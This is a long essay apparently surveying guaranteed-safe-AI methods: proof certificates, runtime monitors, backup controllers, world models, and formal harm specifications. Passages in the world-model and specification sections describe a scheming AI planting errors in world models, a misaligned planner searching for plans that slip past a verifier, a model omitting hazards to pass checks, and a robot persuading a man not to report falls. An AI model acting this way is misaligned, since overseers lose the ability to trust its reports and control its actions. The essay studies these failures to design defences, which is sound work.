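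Next, a proof checker examines the certificate. For the small grid model, the certificate could be a table of N(h) and S(h) for every hour from 0 to 24. A person with a pocket calculator could confirm in an afternoon that the values in each row are at least as high as the two equations require, given the row before.

If there is no valid certificate, the controller doesn't run. This rule will sometimes block a safe controller. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that if a gatekeeper has to judge arbitrary programs and blocks every one with a particular dangerous behaviour, it must also block some programs without that behaviour, however much computing power it has. The theorem doesn't apply to a small model with three states, where the worst-case calculation always gives an answer.

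If the certificate is valid, operators use the controller for a limited time, such as a day. The controller then needs a new approval, or the grid switches to a safe mode. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a shorter period is easier to verify, because the verifier has fewer future events to check. Daily approval also lets engineers update the model with the latest weather forecast or news of a downed power line, but the small daily risks still add up over a year.

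### Checking that the model still fits

While the controller is running, a monitor compares what happens with what the model allows. The monitor is needed even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is correct.

Platzer describes a method called ModelPlex, which derives monitors from the safety proof and also produces a proof that the monitors are correct. One kind checks the controller's decisions, and another checks whether the observed motion fits the model's equations. In the bouncing-ball example, the model assumes the ball loses no energy when it hits the ground. A real ball rises a little less each time, so the monitor would report that the model is wrong.

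Monitoring is harder when the model contains probabilities, because almost any single day is compatible with it. Suppose the chance that the grid becomes stressed has risen to 0.06 per hour, perhaps because of a heatwave. The worst-case risk is then 1.3 in 1,000 per day, which exceeds the looser limit. The operators might set an alarm for any day with three or more stressed hours. If the model is right, the alarm will go off on fewer than one day in 100, but even after the rise it will go off on only about one day in seven. A more sensitive alarm would catch the change sooner, but it would also interrupt the controller more often when nothing has changed.

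A monitor detects some of the model's errors too late. According to the model, a normal grid can't black out without first becoming stressed. If one does, the monitor will certainly detect it, but the blackout will already have happened. Monitors are more useful for quantities that approach dangerous levels gradually, such as the temperature of a power line, because operators then have time to respond.

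Once a monitor has found a mismatch, the engineers need a better model and a new proof. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes a way to change the model, the control software and the proof together so that the safety property still holds. For a large model of a complicated system, people would probably have to redo much of this work, and something else has to run the grid in the meantime.

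### Backup controllers

Engineers have long used simple backup controllers for systems they can't fully verify. In the Simplex architecture, a sophisticated controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simpler one when it detects danger. According to *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), researchers later extended the idea to controllers that contain neural networks. The backup only has to keep the system safe, which makes it much easier to verify. It doesn't have to do the same job as the main controller, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

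Before each action, the decision module has to check whether the backup could still recover afterwards. A car travelling at speed can't stop at once, so if the module waits until the car is about to hit something, the backup may be unable to prevent the collision.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show how to do this without trusting either controller. The system works in short steps:

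1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The backup controller proposes a complete plan that begins with this action and ends in a condition that can continue safely forever, such as a parked car.
3. The decision module checks the plan against a model of the system. If the plan is safe, the module stores it in place of the old one.
4. The system carries out the first action of the stored plan.

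If the new plan is unsafe, or if the check takes too long, the system continues with the old plan, which has already passed. The safety proof is by induction. The system starts with a safe plan, and the module only replaces a safe plan with another safe plan, so there is a safe plan at every step, whatever the two controllers propose.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16 fighter jets that flew towards one another across a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. When the neural networks controlled three jets directly, two came within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, which required a distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. In a test with 15 jets, it was 1,500.5 feet, and the jets formed something like a roundabout, although nobody had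 programmed them to do so.

This result is striking for a fallback because the guarantee held even though both controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. But as Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge, a module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so the method is useful only if the controllers usually propose plans that pass. It also needs an accurate model that runs much faster than real time, and such models exist for aircraft but hardly for an economy.

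A more serious limitation is that the decision module checks the stored plan against the same model that it uses for everything else. This protects against a bad controller, but if the model is wrong, the stored plan may be unsafe too. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of a self-driving car whose backup system has its own world model, with weaker assumptions, and a shorter specification that covers only the most important safety rules. The backup's model might assume nothing about how other drivers behave, for example, and its specification might require only that the car slow down and leave the road.

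### When switching off is unsafe

If a monitor finds a problem with an AI system that designs bridges, the operators can switch it off and lose only time. They can't safely do this with the controller of a moving car. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it into a safe state before shutdown. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise calls for either disabling the AI or passing control to a backup, depending on the case.

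The safe state depends on the system. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, and a drone could fly to the nearest landing site. A group of fast aircraft can't stop in the air, but they can fly in separate circles until people intervene, which must happen before the fuel runs out.

A power grid can't simply shut down when something goes wrong, because supply has to match demand at every moment. The backup has to keep the grid running, perhaps less efficiently and with more power stations on standby. As a last resort it could cut off some districts to save the rest, but only if people have decided beforehand that the specification should allow a small planned outage to prevent a large one.

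The need for a backup also restricts the main controller during normal operation, because the controller must never put the grid into a state from which the backup couldn't recover. If the AI tries to run the grid with almost no spare capacity, the gatekeeper has to block it, even if the AI could manage it. This restriction sacrifices some of the economic benefit of a very capable controller. The loss may grow if people redesign the grid around the AI and the old methods of control no longer work.

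Backups can also interfere with each other. Suppose two neighbouring grids each have a backup plan that relies on emergency power from the other. Each plan may pass its own check, yet both will fail if a heatwave hits both grids at once. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* describes a version of Simplex for several controllers, in which each controller runs its own checks, and warns that reasoning about their interactions is much harder. A country with hundreds of separately approved AI systems would face this problem on a much larger scale.

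Backups are of little help with outputs that can't be taken back. If an AI system designs a new molecule and a laboratory publishes the recipe, no controller can undo that. The safety of such work has to come entirely from the check before release.

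## Building a model of the world that can be trusted

The grid model in the previous section had three states and two probability ranges, and the example took both ranges as given. To use this approach as a fallback, someone would have to build models of far larger systems and give other people good reasons to trust those models.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it. The right-hand column applies their scale to the car about to overtake a bus.

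| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | A car that has only learned to imitate human drivers |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the next few seconds of camera footage |
| 2 | A learned system that generates many causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models they already trust | A network that proposes explanations of how traffic behaves, and gives the standard formula for braking distance a high probability |
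| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | A program that traffic engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | A model with a formal proof that it covers everything the laws of physics allow | A model of the brakes that provably includes every possible stopping distance |
| 5 | None; the safety specification has to hold in every possible world | The software never commands the brakes and the accelerator at the same time |

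A causal model describes what causes what, so people can use it to predict the result of an action nobody has tried. Level 5 gives the strongest guarantee, one that holds in every possible world. Few important claims can be guaranteed this way. For example, whether "the car won't hit the bus" is true depends on facts about the world.

Developers can mix levels of rigour within one system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling sensors very rigorously and using weaker models for social behaviour. If the guarantee depends on both, people can trust it only as far as they trust the weaker model.

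### Models that experts write

Engineers have written good world models by hand for aircraft and self-driving cars, and scientists have done so for epidemics and particle physics. The people who write these models know what they have assumed and where the model stops applying. Dalrymple and colleagues put such models at level 4 or 5, which seems too high. An epidemic model, for example, depends on estimates of how often people meet, which nobody has derived from physics, so level 3 fits better.

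The same paper accepts that hand-written models may never be accurate enough for an AI system that acts on the world economy, an ecosystem or human users directly. Even a model of a power grid has to cover electricity, software, weather and customers, which specialists describe in different mathematical languages. The revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis proposes a common language that would combine such descriptions and represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.

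### Models that language models write

AI systems could write much of the world model. A convenient format is the probabilistic program, which is ordinary computer code that also makes random choices. One line might make tomorrow hot with a probability of 0.2. The next might make electricity demand exceed a safe level with a probability of 0.3 on a hot day and 0.01 on any other day. The chance of excessive demand is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 6.8%. People can also use the program to reason backwards. If demand was excessive, the chance that the day was hot is 0.06/0.068, or 88%. An expert who thinks 0.3 is too low can find and change it, which she couldn't do with the weights of a neural network.

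Researchers have built several systems that write world models as programs. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), a language model translates a question and some observations into formal expressions, adds background knowledge and outlines what depends on what. It then writes a probabilistic program, and Bayesian inference within that program gives the answer. *Agent2World* (2025) turns a text description into a program, for example in Python, that defines the possible actions and their effects. Each action leads to exactly one next state, so these programs do not model chance.

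*One Life to Learn* (2025) describes a system that infers the rules of Crafter-OO, a video game with chance events, by exploring it without a set goal. The system represents the rules as a collection of programs and multiplies their predictions together, giving some programs more weight than others. In principle, people can inspect these rules one at a time. However, the system learns by exploring freely, and nobody would let an AI system explore the conditions that cause blackouts on a real power grid.

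*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a loop for modeling unfamiliar environments. A language model writes a world model as a program, a verifier looks for situations that break the specification, and the language model revises the program. Delgrange also suggests training the language model with the verifier's results as a reward. The language model could then learn to pass more often by leaving hazards out of the world model, so the training would also have to reward accurate predictions of what happens in the real environment.

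Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* opposes fully automating the modelling, since a scheming AI could build errors into the model. It calls for narrow AI systems to assist human experts, who should ideally be able to audit every model in full. Human reading speed would then limit how quickly models can grow.

### Learning many causal models from data

Another option is to learn the world model from measurements. Many machine learning methods give wrong answers with high confidence in unfamiliar situations, so Dalrymple and colleagues favour Bayesian learning, which assigns probabilities to many theories and updates them as data come in. For example, suppose two theories of a recurring fault start out equally likely. If a week's data are four times as probable under the first theory as under the second, the first theory's probability rises to 0.8.

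Nobody can do this calculation exactly for all possible theories, so researchers approximate it. They can train a neural network to propose theories roughly in proportion to their probability, which is the basis of Bengio's plan to bound harm by consulting many theories. Or they can run many candidate theories in parallel and shift effort towards those that predict the data best. Both approximations should improve with more computing power.

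The level 2 test for such a system is whether it gives enough weight to good existing models. This is sensible, but it can't reveal whether the system has missed a danger that no scientist has modelled yet.

### Models proved from physics

The most ambitious method is to prove that a simple model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. This means that whenever the detailed system can move from one state to another, the simple model allows the corresponding move, though it may also allow moves that never happen.

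Suppose a road is divided into 10-metre sections, and a car travels between 12 and 18 metres each second. Wherever the car starts within a section, one second later it will be one or two sections further on. A model that tracks only the car's section and allows both moves is therefore sound. After ten seconds, the real car is between 120 and 190 metres from the start of its first section, and the model puts it between 100 and 210 metres away. The model's range is less precise but includes every position the real car could reach, so a proof that the car cannot hit anything within 210 metres also holds for the real car.

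Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physics is accurate enough for this purpose, as long as the specification also keeps the system within conditions where the theories are known to hold. They expect the computation to be immense and suggest reducing it by building models in layers, the way scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms.

### People as a set of possible behaviours

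The Knightian treatment of human behaviour, introduced earlier with the pedestrian on the kerb, works best when physics limits what people can do. Suppose a warehouse robot shares a floor with a worker who can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The model includes every path she could take, rather than predicting one, and the verifier has to show that the robot is safe for all of them. After half a second she must be within 1 metre of where she started, and after five seconds within 10 metres. A robot that can stop in half a second can therefore work fairly close to her, but one that can't interrupt a five-second movement needs a much larger empty space.

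The warehouse owner can shrink the set of behaviours by putting up a fence. Modellers may then assume that workers stay on their side, and an inspector can check the fence. This is much safer than assuming that workers will obey a painted line.

Large groups of people can be easier to model than individuals. If a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, with a typical variation of 1 kilowatt, total demand is 1,000 megawatts with a typical variation of only 1 megawatt. This assumes that the households act independently. An AI system that sends all of them the same price signal could make them switch on their appliances together, and the calculation would no longer apply.

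The set is harder to define when an AI system talks to people, because what they might do with its words has no limit comparable to a top speed. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from manipulation by messages below a certain length, but admitted that nobody knows the right length. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots.

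### What researchers have built

Most methods for verifying learned policies use some abstraction of the policy and its environment, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). The value of the resulting guarantee depends on what the abstraction leaves out. Some researchers can now measure or prove how large an abstraction's errors are, but only for fairly small systems.

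Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, start with known equations f that are too complicated for a verifier. They train a neural network N to imitate the equations, and then prove that

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε

for every state x in a chosen region. In other words, no part of the network's output is ever wrong by more than ε. To prove this, a computer divides the region into boxes. In each box it replaces f with a linear approximation and a proven limit on that approximation's error, then searches exhaustively for a point where the network could be off by more than ε. If it finds a point that turns out to be harmless under the original equations, it splits the box and tries again. A verifier can then study N instead of f, as long as it allows for an arbitrary disturbance of up to ε at each step.

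The method works for systems with up to seven dimensions, meaning that up to seven numbers describe the state. The computation needed grows quickly with more dimensions. With ten slices per dimension, seven dimensions give ten million boxes and 20 give 10²⁰, although the method needs fewer because it splits only where necessary. The proof also doesn't show whether the equations describe the real machine, because it only measures the distance from the equations.

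Without equations, researchers have to estimate a model's error from samples. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) presents a method that learns a small world model and a policy at the same time, and applies it to a grid of nine rooms with 11 adversaries. The error L is the average difference between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy's score is also between 0 and 1, and a success counts for less by a factor γ for each step it takes. The average gap between the policy's score in the model and its real score is then at most

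γL / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and an error of 1%, the limit is 0.99, which is almost useless for a score that can't exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 0.01 requires an error of about 0.01%. By the paper's formula, estimating the limit to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 150 million simulated steps.

An average error can also hide a serious mistake in a place the policy seldom visits. In an example from Delgrange, a delivery robot discovers a shortcut through a warehouse. The world model predicts the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. If only one training step in 10,000 took place there, a completely wrong model of the shortcut would add 0.0001 to L. Delgrange notes that current error estimates are conservative and often static, and proposes updating them as the robot's behaviour changes. The verifier could then reject the shortcut until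 the robot had gathered more data.

Pooling data can reduce the number of samples needed. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) allows several probabilities in a model to depend on the same unknown quantity, so evidence about one also narrows the possible range of the others. Suppose a grid has 100 switches, and engineers have watched each one operate 300 times without a failure. By the 3/n rule, they can put an upper limit of 1% on each switch's failure rate. If all the switches share one failure rate, the combined data lower that limit to 0.01%. The engineers need good grounds for treating the switches as identical, since one bad batch would invalidate the result. Very large systems would need this method combined with abstraction, which the paper leaves to future work.

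### Proofs about symbols and facts about the world

In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification would not give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. His first objection is that proofs apply to symbols, whereas the threats are physical. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified the design of its landing computer, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. An analysis he cites attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

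Ammann replies that a model can support a guarantee without being exact. If it includes an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, and that limit is correct, engineers can rely on it without knowing the precise temperature. The model of the car and its 10-metre sections works in the same way. But someone has to establish that the limit is sound, meaning that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees under all the relevant conditions, and a proof checker can't do this.

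Dickson's second objection is that the systems involved in serious threats are too complex to model. Omohundro answered that physicists already know the laws governing everyday matter. Other readers questioned how much this helps. One pointed out that engineers use different approximations for each kind of problem and often rely on experiments to connect them. He doubted that anyone who knew only the fundamental laws could predict how water freezes under pressure. Scientists therefore have many reliable models of particular materials and machines, but few complete proofs that start from the laws of physics and reach a working device.

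The third objection concerns initial conditions, meaning the state of the world when the prediction starts. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes and still contained errors that people had to correct by hand. Ammann replies that a model needs complete data only if it has to make exact predictions.

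Ammann's reply works well for systems in which small differences stay small. If an error grows by 10% per step, an uncertainty of 1 millimetre becomes about 12 centimetres after 50 steps and 14 metres after 100. A sound model has to include that whole range, so its guarantee soon becomes too vague to use. Ammann accepts that the approach is best suited to fields that are well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics.

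### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order DNA by specifying its sequence, and synthesis machines then produce it. This has many medical uses, but someone could order part of a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. The world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease.

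In a footnote, they acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that people can learn only from observation. They suggest inferring the missing facts from data and allowing cautiously for uncertainty.

Dickson thinks this greatly understates the difficulty. A sequence might encode a new virus, or it might do harm after someone inserts it into a human cell's DNA. He argues that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who turned down co-authorship of the 2024 paper, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the proposal would require something like a thousand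 years of progress in microbiology.

Ammann suggests asking the easier question of whether the virus could get into a human cell at all. A computer would model whether each protein that the virus encodes could interact with each protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. For a virus with 30 proteins and a list of 3,000 surface proteins, this would take 90,000 small models. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect people. The test would also block some helpful gene therapies, so she proposes permitting a flagged sequence when scientists have an antibody that neutralises it. She says all this is too hard for current technology.

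Omohundro suggests avoiding the biology altogether. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the guarantee would be only that the machine never produces anything else.

| Guarantee | What people have to model | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence won't harm anyone | How any new molecule affects the human body | Far beyond current biology |
| The virus can't enter human cells | Contacts between viral proteins and proteins on human cells | Blocks some useful therapies and misses harm that occurs in other ways |
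| The machine makes only sequences on the list | The machine and possible attacks on it | No new sequence without the board's approval |

Omohundro's version is by far the most realistic, because engineers can design the machine to be easy to verify. But the board still has to decide which sequences are safe. If an untrusted AI system designs a new medicine, the guarantee doesn't help the board judge whether to add it to the list. Ammann's proposal would help the board somewhat, but it wouldn't cover Dickson's example of someone inserting DNA into a cell by other means.

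### Whether dangerous AI implies good models

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the claim that the world is too complex by pointing out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. Ammann adds that guaranteed safe AI may need no more assumptions than other methods, apart from solving alignment itself. This overlooks an advantage of testing. When engineers drive a heavy lorry across a bridge, the test includes any rust that nobody knew about, whereas a calculation includes rust only if someone thought of it. However, a calculation can cover loads and storms that nobody has tested.

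Their other reply is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans. They argue that such a system would need to predict the world well, so if AI can be that dangerous, adequate world models must be possible.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because causing harm usually requires less knowledge than ruling it out. Suppose a building has 1,000 possible ways in, and a model has an independent 99% chance of describing each one correctly. A guard who wants to certify that the building is secure needs the model to be right about all 1,000, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. A thief needs only one way that works, and he can try a door, find it locked and move on, so he may succeed with hardly any model.

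Google DeepMind's table tennis robot, which Ammann mentions as a success for simplified models, illustrates the difference. It trained in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat, and it later won some of its matches against people. But the simplification had no proven error limit, and a robot can win a match while missing many shots.

Unlike the thief, the guard can err on the side of caution. If she is unsure whether a door is locked, she can treat it as open and post someone there. A sound model handles uncertainty the same way, so the guarantee doesn't require perfect knowledge. But the less she knows, the more doors she has to guard, and if she knows too little, she has to close the building.

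People may be unable to read even a good model, since an AI system's knowledge can be spread across billions of weights. If the AI writes out its knowledge in a readable form, people still have to check that it has left out nothing important, and a scheming AI would have a reason to leave something out.

Untrusted AI also makes the world model's errors more dangerous. Suppose the model wrongly approves one harmful plan in every 10,000 plans. If the planner isn't looking for these errors, the risk is about one in 10,000 each time. But a misaligned planner that can search a million plans will find about 100 harmful ones that pass, and it can choose among them. A model that is accurate on average may therefore be good enough for a trustworthy planner but not for a fallback, which has to assume the planner might be looking for errors.

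In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but frontier AI in general when arguing that guarantees are needed. He called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old. The seven-dimensional systems and nine-room grids show that parts of the method work, but they don't yet answer his complaint about scale.

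Ammann names electrical grids, supply chains and research processes as good candidates for this approach, and argues that many separate narrow applications could add up to something fairly general. She limits the approach to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, because a more capable system might find a way to cause harm that even a model proved from known physics leaves out.

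## Writing down what counts as safe

A world model predicts the outcomes of an AI system's actions, but people still have to state which outcomes they accept. This was easy for the power grid, because "no blackout in the next 24 hours" refers directly to one of the model's three states. It is much harder for a home robot that should cook and clean for an elderly man without harming him.

### Levels of specification

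Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to write it.

A verifier could not use any of the lowest three levels in a proof. Level 0 has no specification. At level 1, a pool of human judges rates the robot's behaviour by intuition. At level 2, developers write a rule in ordinary language, such as "don't endanger him", and a black-box AI system interprets it.

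Formal rules begin at level 3, where engineers write them by hand for limited properties. For example, the robot's arm might have to stay below a certain speed whenever a person is within a metre of it. Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write such rules.

A level 4 specification is a logical formula in which a neural network determines what some of the words refer to. For example, the formula might limit the chance that the man is in distress, using a network trained to recognise distress. At level 5, AI systems write the specification in small parts and people audit every part.

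At level 6, people write a comprehensive definition of safety by hand. For the robot, the definition would have to cover falls, burns, wrong medicines, fraud and much else. A level 7 specification would encode everything people might want in every context, and nobody has come close to writing one.

The ranking assumes that each specification is correct, but a short rule without mistakes may well protect the man better than an ambitious one with a gap.

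### How a specification differs from a reward function

Developers often use a reward function to express what they want from an AI system. The function scores the system's behavior numerically, and the system learns to get the highest total score it can.

If the robot earns a point for every crumb it removes, there is no limit to the points it can earn. Suppose instead that a specification requires the floor to be clean by eight o'clock with a probability of at least 0.99. Once the robot reaches 0.99, it gains nothing by optimising further, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues exclude scores without an upper limit. This benefit disappears if developers train the robot to push the probability towards 1, because it might then lock the man out of the kitchen to make a clean floor slightly more certain.

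Specifications can also express things that reward functions typically can't. They can refer to time, for instance by requiring the robot to unlock the front door within ten seconds of the smoke alarm sounding and keep it unlocked until the alarm stops. They can refer to what would have happened otherwise, such as whether the man would have fallen if the robot had stayed in its cupboard. They can compare several possible histories, for instance by requiring that the robot's medical advice would be the same if the man were poorer.

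### Two formal definitions of harm

A general-purpose assistant may need a specification that mentions harm in general. Philosophers have found serious counterexamples to the obvious definition, which is that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If a man decides not to give his friend a set of golf clubs, the friend is worse off than he would have been, yet few people would call this harm. If a heart attack kills a man a moment before a cannonball would have, it harms him even though he would have died anyway.

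Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with the golf clubs by adding a default utility, which is roughly how well off the person could normally expect to be. Utilities run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. An action harms a person if:

1. the actual outcome has a lower utility than the default; and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

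The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not really have led to something worse.

The test for causation is whether the outcome changes when the action is replaced with the alternative, possibly while some other facts are held fixed. In the heart attack case, the fact held fixed is that the cannonball killed nobody. Without the heart attack, the man would then have lived, so the heart attack caused his death.

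The first thesis of the Safeguarded AI programme takes a different approach. As an example of a specification, Dalrymple gives a limit that amounts to

P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control, and would not have if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

Both halves assume the same chance events, such as weather and equipment faults. The limit applies only to new harm, and harm that the AI prevents doesn't offset it, so a controller can fail even if it makes people safer overall. Suppose that blackouts hurt someone on ten days in 10,000 without an AI controller and on only three with it. If two of those three injuries are new, the controller has reduced harm by 70% but still fails, because two new injuries in 10,000 days exceed the limit.

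A case from Beckers and colleagues shows how much depends on the default. A self-driving car carrying Bob detects a stationary car ahead that it will hit in eight seconds if it stays on course. The system is designed to give a driver ten seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Hitting the other car would have injured him much more. Let his utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car.

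| Definition | Default | Verdict on steering into the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Beckers and colleagues | Bob arrives unhurt (utility 1) | Harm, but not strict harm |
| Beckers and colleagues | Bob gets the best result the car could achieve (utility 0.5) | No harm |
| Safeguarded AI | "Doing nothing" means staying on course | Doesn't count, because Bob would have been hurt anyway |
| Safeguarded AI | "Doing nothing" means leaving the driving to Bob, who would have braked in time | Counts towards the limit |

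The first verdict comes from the same method as in the heart attack example. If we hold fixed that Bob's car never hits the stationary car, he would have been unhurt without the fence. The harm isn't strict, because staying on course would in fact have been worse. Bob objects that he could have swerved around the stationary car if his own car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes that option, the harm is strict.

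Beckers and colleagues regard the flexible default as an advantage because it shows exactly what people disagree about. For example, a waiter who gets no tip is worse off than he could expect to be if he works in the United States, but not if he works in a country where few people tip. But in a specification, someone has to settle the disagreement before the AI acts.

In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson measure the harm an action does by comparing its outcome with that of a default action, such as following clinical guidelines. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows the guidelines could by this measure never harm anyone, even if a patient has a terrible allergic reaction. The three reply that using a default utility labels some actions harmful that intuitively are not.

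Deciding whether an action caused harm is also computationally intractable in general. Beckers and colleagues expect this to matter little because their models will have few variables, but a fallback might need very large models. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that it would be very difficult to apply in a complex world model.

### How specifications fail

A specification often has to use a proxy for something that is hard to measure. The robot's builders might limit the number of falls the man reports, which normally tracks the number of real falls. But a capable system looking for the easiest way to stay within the limit could persuade him not to report his falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to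 be highly accurate if the system it restrains is good at planning.

Developers could try to learn people's preferences from data instead. Suppose the man takes his tablets every day and his daughter visits every day. He may want to be healthy or to please her, and developers can't tell which from watching such days, no matter how many they observe. The difference matters when she goes on holiday. Most kinds of data leave ambiguities like this one, however much developers collect. The learned preferences are also usually represented by a neural network, which people can't audit as they could a written rule.

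Other failures are simple omissions. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe a specification for a sorting program that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because it doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. Experts make such mistakes in serious software too. According to *DafnyCert* (2026), the specification of IronFleet, a formally verified distributed system, didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. IronFleet did so anyway, but a program that charged a customer twice could have passed the same check.

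### How often AI-written specifications miss the point

AI systems could write specifications much faster than people. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that checking them then becomes the main difficulty, because only the user knows what the user meant. If someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the right answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. A formal specification has to choose one, and a proof checker will accept a correct proof that a program meets the specification, whichever answer it chose.

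Several recent studies measured how often AI systems write correct specifications for small programs. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 581 programming problems and asked for specifications instead of solutions. They tested each specification on correct and incorrect answers, including cases that human competitors had devised to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a faithful specification for 77.8% of the problems, and other frontier models managed 51% to 58%. The models often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. Their specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones.

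*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower success rates, between 1% and 28% for six models, but these probably reflect weak proving more than bad specifications. The paper's method requires an AI system to prove that a specification accepts each correct example. The best AI prover did this for every example on only 30% of the specifications that human experts had written and reviewed.

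Human specifications are a poor standard anyway. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to help audit a benchmark of 161 problems, and found arguable errors in 80 of its human-written reference specifications. The benchmark's creators accepted every finding. Another 13 problems had descriptions with more than one defensible reading. Over several attempts, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems, although this figure rests largely on the agents' own judgement.

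An AI system that sees a program before writing its specification may describe what the program does instead of what it should do. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a written requirement and a faulty program, without telling them it was faulty. Only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs received a specification that clearly matched the requirement. Most of the other attempts were harmless, because the specification was unusable or the program failed the check anyway. But between 4% and 9% of the faulty programs passed, depending on the model, and in most of these cases the specification had copied the program's error. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning mode, so these rates may overstate the problem. Still, whoever specifies what an AI controller must do should probably write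 the specification before seeing the controller.

Successful proofs don't reveal these errors. *AuXSpec* (2026) found 14 specification errors in a set of 300 problems. In nine cases, only human reviewers noticed the error, after the wrong statement had already been proved. The reviewers missed two others, which were found when someone tried to prove the program correct.

Newer models probably do better than those in these studies. But the tasks were far easier than defining harm, because a programming problem comes with a fairly precise description and examples of correct answers.

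### Narrow rules and conservative rules

The most reliable response is to specify less. Given a world model, engineers can easily require that a car hits nobody, even though they can't write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" in which some rules take priority over others, so that the car may cross a white line to avoid a child. But narrow rules leave out every harm that their writers didn't consider relevant. They suit a car much better than a chatbot, whose advice can do harm in too many ways to list.

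A conservative rule forbids everything that might be harmful, along with many things that aren't. Such a rule might keep the robot out of any room with a person in it. Some researchers have tried to formalise a much broader rule, under which an AI system has no incentive to influence the outside world. Developers can also write several definitions of harm and require the system to avoid harm under all of them, so that one definition may cover what another leaves out. Each added definition blocks more safe actions. If a system refuses almost everything, its operators will be tempted to relax the rules until it becomes useful, and they may not know which changes are dangerous.

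### Finding mistakes with examples

People judge concrete cases more easily than formulas. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that finds inputs for which different readings of a request give different results and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The same method could help settle what counts as harm by asking people about cases like Bob's.

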